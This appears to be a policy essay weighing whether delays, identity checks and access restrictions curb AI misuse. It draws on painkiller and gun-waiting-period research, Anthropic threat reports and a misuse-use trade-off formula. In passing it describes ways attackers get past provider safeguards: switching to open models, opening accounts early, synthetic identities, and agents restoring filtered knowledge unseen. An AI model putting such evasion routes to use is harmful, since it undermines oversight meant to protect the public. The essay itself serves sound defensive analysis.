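Brand, Bale and colleagues (2024), in *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England*, asked 127 hospital patients where they had got their tablets. In 77 percent of cases the tablets were already at home. Patients who had bought them for the purpose took about twice as many and scored higher on a scale of suicidal intent. Pack limits had not stopped these patients, who had planned ahead and were in more danger.

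AI misuse probably divides in the same way. Delay works against impulsive acts because the impulse may pass before the wait ends. It might stop someone who wants to make a fake sexual image of an acquaintance after a quarrel. A two-week check would barely slow a salaried espionage team, which can open its accounts two weeks before it needs them and work on other targets in the meantime. WDBO, a US broadcaster, reports that the misusers in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report included spyware vendors and state-sponsored groups. These are patient organisations, although Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable.

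Organised groups can still make mistakes. The 2025 espionage group had to check everything Claude produced because some of it was invented, and each extra step is another chance to leave a trace. But the 17 percent figure from handguns and the 43 percent figure from painkillers shouldn't be applied to a group like that.

### The nearest substitute

The study by Arnold and Priestley also measured displacement. According to ICPSR, waiting periods had the largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state without one, presumably because people nearer the border could drive across and buy a gun.

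An AI user can switch providers in minutes or download an open model, which in 2026 was roughly four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Pushing attackers to a weaker model can still make the public safer, but that depends on how many attacks the original provider was stopping. Suppose attackers who use a monitored model would succeed 60 percent of the time if nobody intervened, and the provider stops half of them, leaving a success rate of 30 percent. If a new restriction pushes them all to an unmonitored model, the public is safer if they succeed 20 percent of the time with it, but less safe if they succeed 40 percent of the time. In the 40 percent case, the restriction would have no net effect if a quarter of the attackers gave up instead of switching, because 75 percent of 40 is 30.

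This is an argument for Anthropic's practice of passing Fable's blocked requests to an older model. The attacker gets weaker help but may stay on a service that keeps records.

Anthropic says that its September 2026 cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that only one, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. Safeguards on the stronger models may have kept attackers away. But the cases run from December 2025 to August 2026, and the public could use Fable for only about two of those months. Attackers may also have found the older models good enough.

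Restricting one copy of a tool sometimes does little because others can rebuild it. Anderljung and Hazell describe how two researchers in 2021 changed MegaSyn, a drug-design program, to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Running on a 2015 laptop, it produced more than 40,000 candidates in a few hours, including some it predicted would be deadlier than known nerve agents. The researchers had built MegaSyn from public data and software.

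Anderljung and Hazell would still restrict such programs, because even if some people can build their own, it is worthwhile to reduce the number able to cause harm. They expect checks on physical steps to be more effective, such as requiring chemical synthesis companies to screen their orders. Someone with a list of molecules still has to get one made, and far fewer places can do that than can run a program.

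### Caught part-way

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company detects suspicious activity, investigates it, identifies the culprit where it can, and bans the accounts. If staff always finished one step before starting the next, every hour spent on identification would delay the ban. But an early ban warns the attacker before investigators have found the other accounts.

In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic banned accounts over the ten days after it detected the activity. An attack sequence took up to four hours, so an account that ran without a break until the tenth day could have completed at least 60. In the 2026 case of the stolen API key, misuse lasted about three weeks. Both cases show that persistent attackers leave signs, but neither response came soon enough to prevent all the harm.

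Such reports cover only the cases that a provider caught. A provider could estimate how many it missed by comparing two independent ways of finding misuse, much as biologists estimate fish populations by marking and releasing some fish and then fishing again. Suppose automatic tools find 60 malicious accounts, tips from outside find 40, and 20 accounts appear on both lists. The tools found half of the accounts in the tips, so they probably found about half of all malicious accounts, or 60 out of about 120. The two lists together contain 80, so about 40 remain undetected. The true number is probably higher, because attackers careful enough to evade one method tend to evade the other too. Anthropic already draws on its own tools, intelligence partners and public sources, so it may have the data for such an estimate.

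### The misuse-use trade-off

Anderljung and Hazell propose weighing a restriction by what they call its Misuse-Use Tradeoff. In plain terms, their formula multiplies four ratios:

(number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm ÷ average value) × (share of misuses affected ÷ share of uses affected) × (effect on each misuse ÷ effect on each use)

The first two compare the harm a system does with the good it does. The other two measure how well the restriction targets misuse. A result above 1 means that the restriction prevents more harm than it costs legitimate users. (One sentence in the paper turns the targeting ratio upside down, but the formula has it the right way up.)

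Suppose a model handles 100,000 honest security jobs a month, worth $50 each, and 100 malicious ones that do $20,000 of harm each. A new check blocks 60 percent of the malicious jobs and 2 percent of the honest ones. A blocked attacker turns to a weaker tool and does half the harm. A blocked honest user also finds another way, but loses a quarter of the job's value. The formula gives

0.001 × 400 × 30 × 2 = 24.

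The check avoids $600,000 of harm and costs honest users $25,000. Changing one assumption at a time can reverse the result:

| Assumption | Harm avoided | Cost to honest users | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $600,000 | $25,000 | 24 |
| Attackers find a substitute almost as good and do only 2% less harm | $24,000 | $25,000 | 0.96 |
| One in 100 blocked honest jobs leaves a flaw that later costs $30,000 | $600,000 | $625,000 | 0.96 |

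The last row matters for security work, where the blocked user may be the person who would have found the flaw first. The formula also leaves out the cost of running the check and the privacy lost by everyone who has to pass it. A single catastrophic misuse could do more harm than all the others combined, but nobody knows how likely one is, so the average harm is often mostly a guess.

Some restrictions also benefit honest users. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in filtering it.

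There is little data on how much legitimate work gets blocked. According to an early figure from Anthropic, its classifiers intervened in under 5 percent of Fable 5 sessions, but that figure doesn't separate honest users from attackers or measure what the honest users lost. A provider could have reviewers grade a random sample of 400 blocked sessions, which would give the share that came from honest users to within about five percentage points. It could then ask those users what happened to their work.

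The painkiller research includes a check of this kind. Smaller paracetamol packs might have pushed patients towards anti-inflammatory drugs, which can cause stomach bleeding. Gunnell and colleagues found that prescriptions for those drugs rose only in line with those for other painkillers, and they saw no sign that hospital admissions for bleeding had increased. They acknowledged that growing use of ulcer medicines might have hidden some of the harm.

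### Who runs the gate

Restricting access gives power to whoever decides who gets access. Anthropic judges which security firms may use its strongest model without the usual safeguards, and it also sells a product that scans customers' code for flaws, so some applicants may be its competitors. Governments can also pressure a gatekeeper, as the June export order showed. Anderljung and Hazell add that keeping academics away from leading models weakens society's ability to scrutinise those models.

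They also argue that detection often works best when its details stay secret, just as speed cameras work better when drivers don't know where they are. But customers can't challenge a rule they can't see. A provider could let an outside reviewer see the rule and hear appeals. Published criteria and deadlines would also help. An independent body could issue credentials that several providers accept, so that one provider's refusal wouldn't shut a firm out of the whole market.

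Competition would also limit a gatekeeper's power by letting rejected customers go elsewhere, but it would give rejected attackers the same option. Friction is most effective when no other company offers the capability, which is also when a wrongful refusal does the most damage. An appeals process therefore matters most for capabilities that only one or two companies have.

Friction burdens small organisations more because much of the time and money it requires is the same whatever an organisation's size. If an application takes 20 hours, a two-person firm spends ten hours per user, while a company with 75 users spends 16 minutes on each. The small firm may also lose its only client during a two-week wait. State-funded attackers can easily supply the time and money, so a check that requires nothing else may admit them while excluding poorly funded defenders.

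Providers can reduce the burden by letting professional associations vouch for their members, or by giving new firms limited access at first. They can also choose checks that are easier for honest applicants than for dishonest ones. A real penetration tester can usually get the target's owner to confirm the job in a few minutes, while an attacker would have to forge the confirmation. Evidence from gun policy gives some support for checking buyers as well as delaying them. RAND (2026) reports increased confidence that laws requiring a permit to buy a gun may reduce homicides.

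### When an agent does the work

AI agents weaken friction that comes from the labour or skill an attack requires, as the beginner who breached 14 companies showed, but a fixed waiting period does not get shorter when the attacker works faster.

Suppose a conversion takes 100 hours of work followed by a 48-hour hold, and the first conspicuous step comes after 60 hours. Lead time is then 88 hours, made up of the remaining 40 hours of work and the hold. An agent that works ten times as fast reaches that step after six hours, which leaves four hours of work and the hold, or 52 hours. Without the hold, the agent would have cut lead time from 40 hours to four.

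Agents may also weaken the effect of delay on impulsive people. A tedious job gives someone time to reconsider, but a person who hands it to an agent in anger and goes to bed may find it finished in the morning. A hold restores that time to reconsider only if the person must then confirm the request in a way the agent can't, such as by touching a hardware key.

Identity checks fall in between. An agent can fill in many applications at once, and as early as August 2025 Anthropic described AI-powered synthetic identity services. Getting a real client to vouch for a fictitious firm is still much harder.

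Agents help defenders too. Egler and colleagues' agent audited a fine-tuning job in minutes for about $1. Providers can also monitor the agents they host, so an attacker who uses one to prepare a conversion may reveal the plan early. Neither advantage applies to an agent built on an open model and running on a private machine. There, the main obstacles to restoring filtered knowledge have been choosing the right scientific papers and having the skill to run the training. A capable agent could do much of the selection and training without being seen by outsiders.
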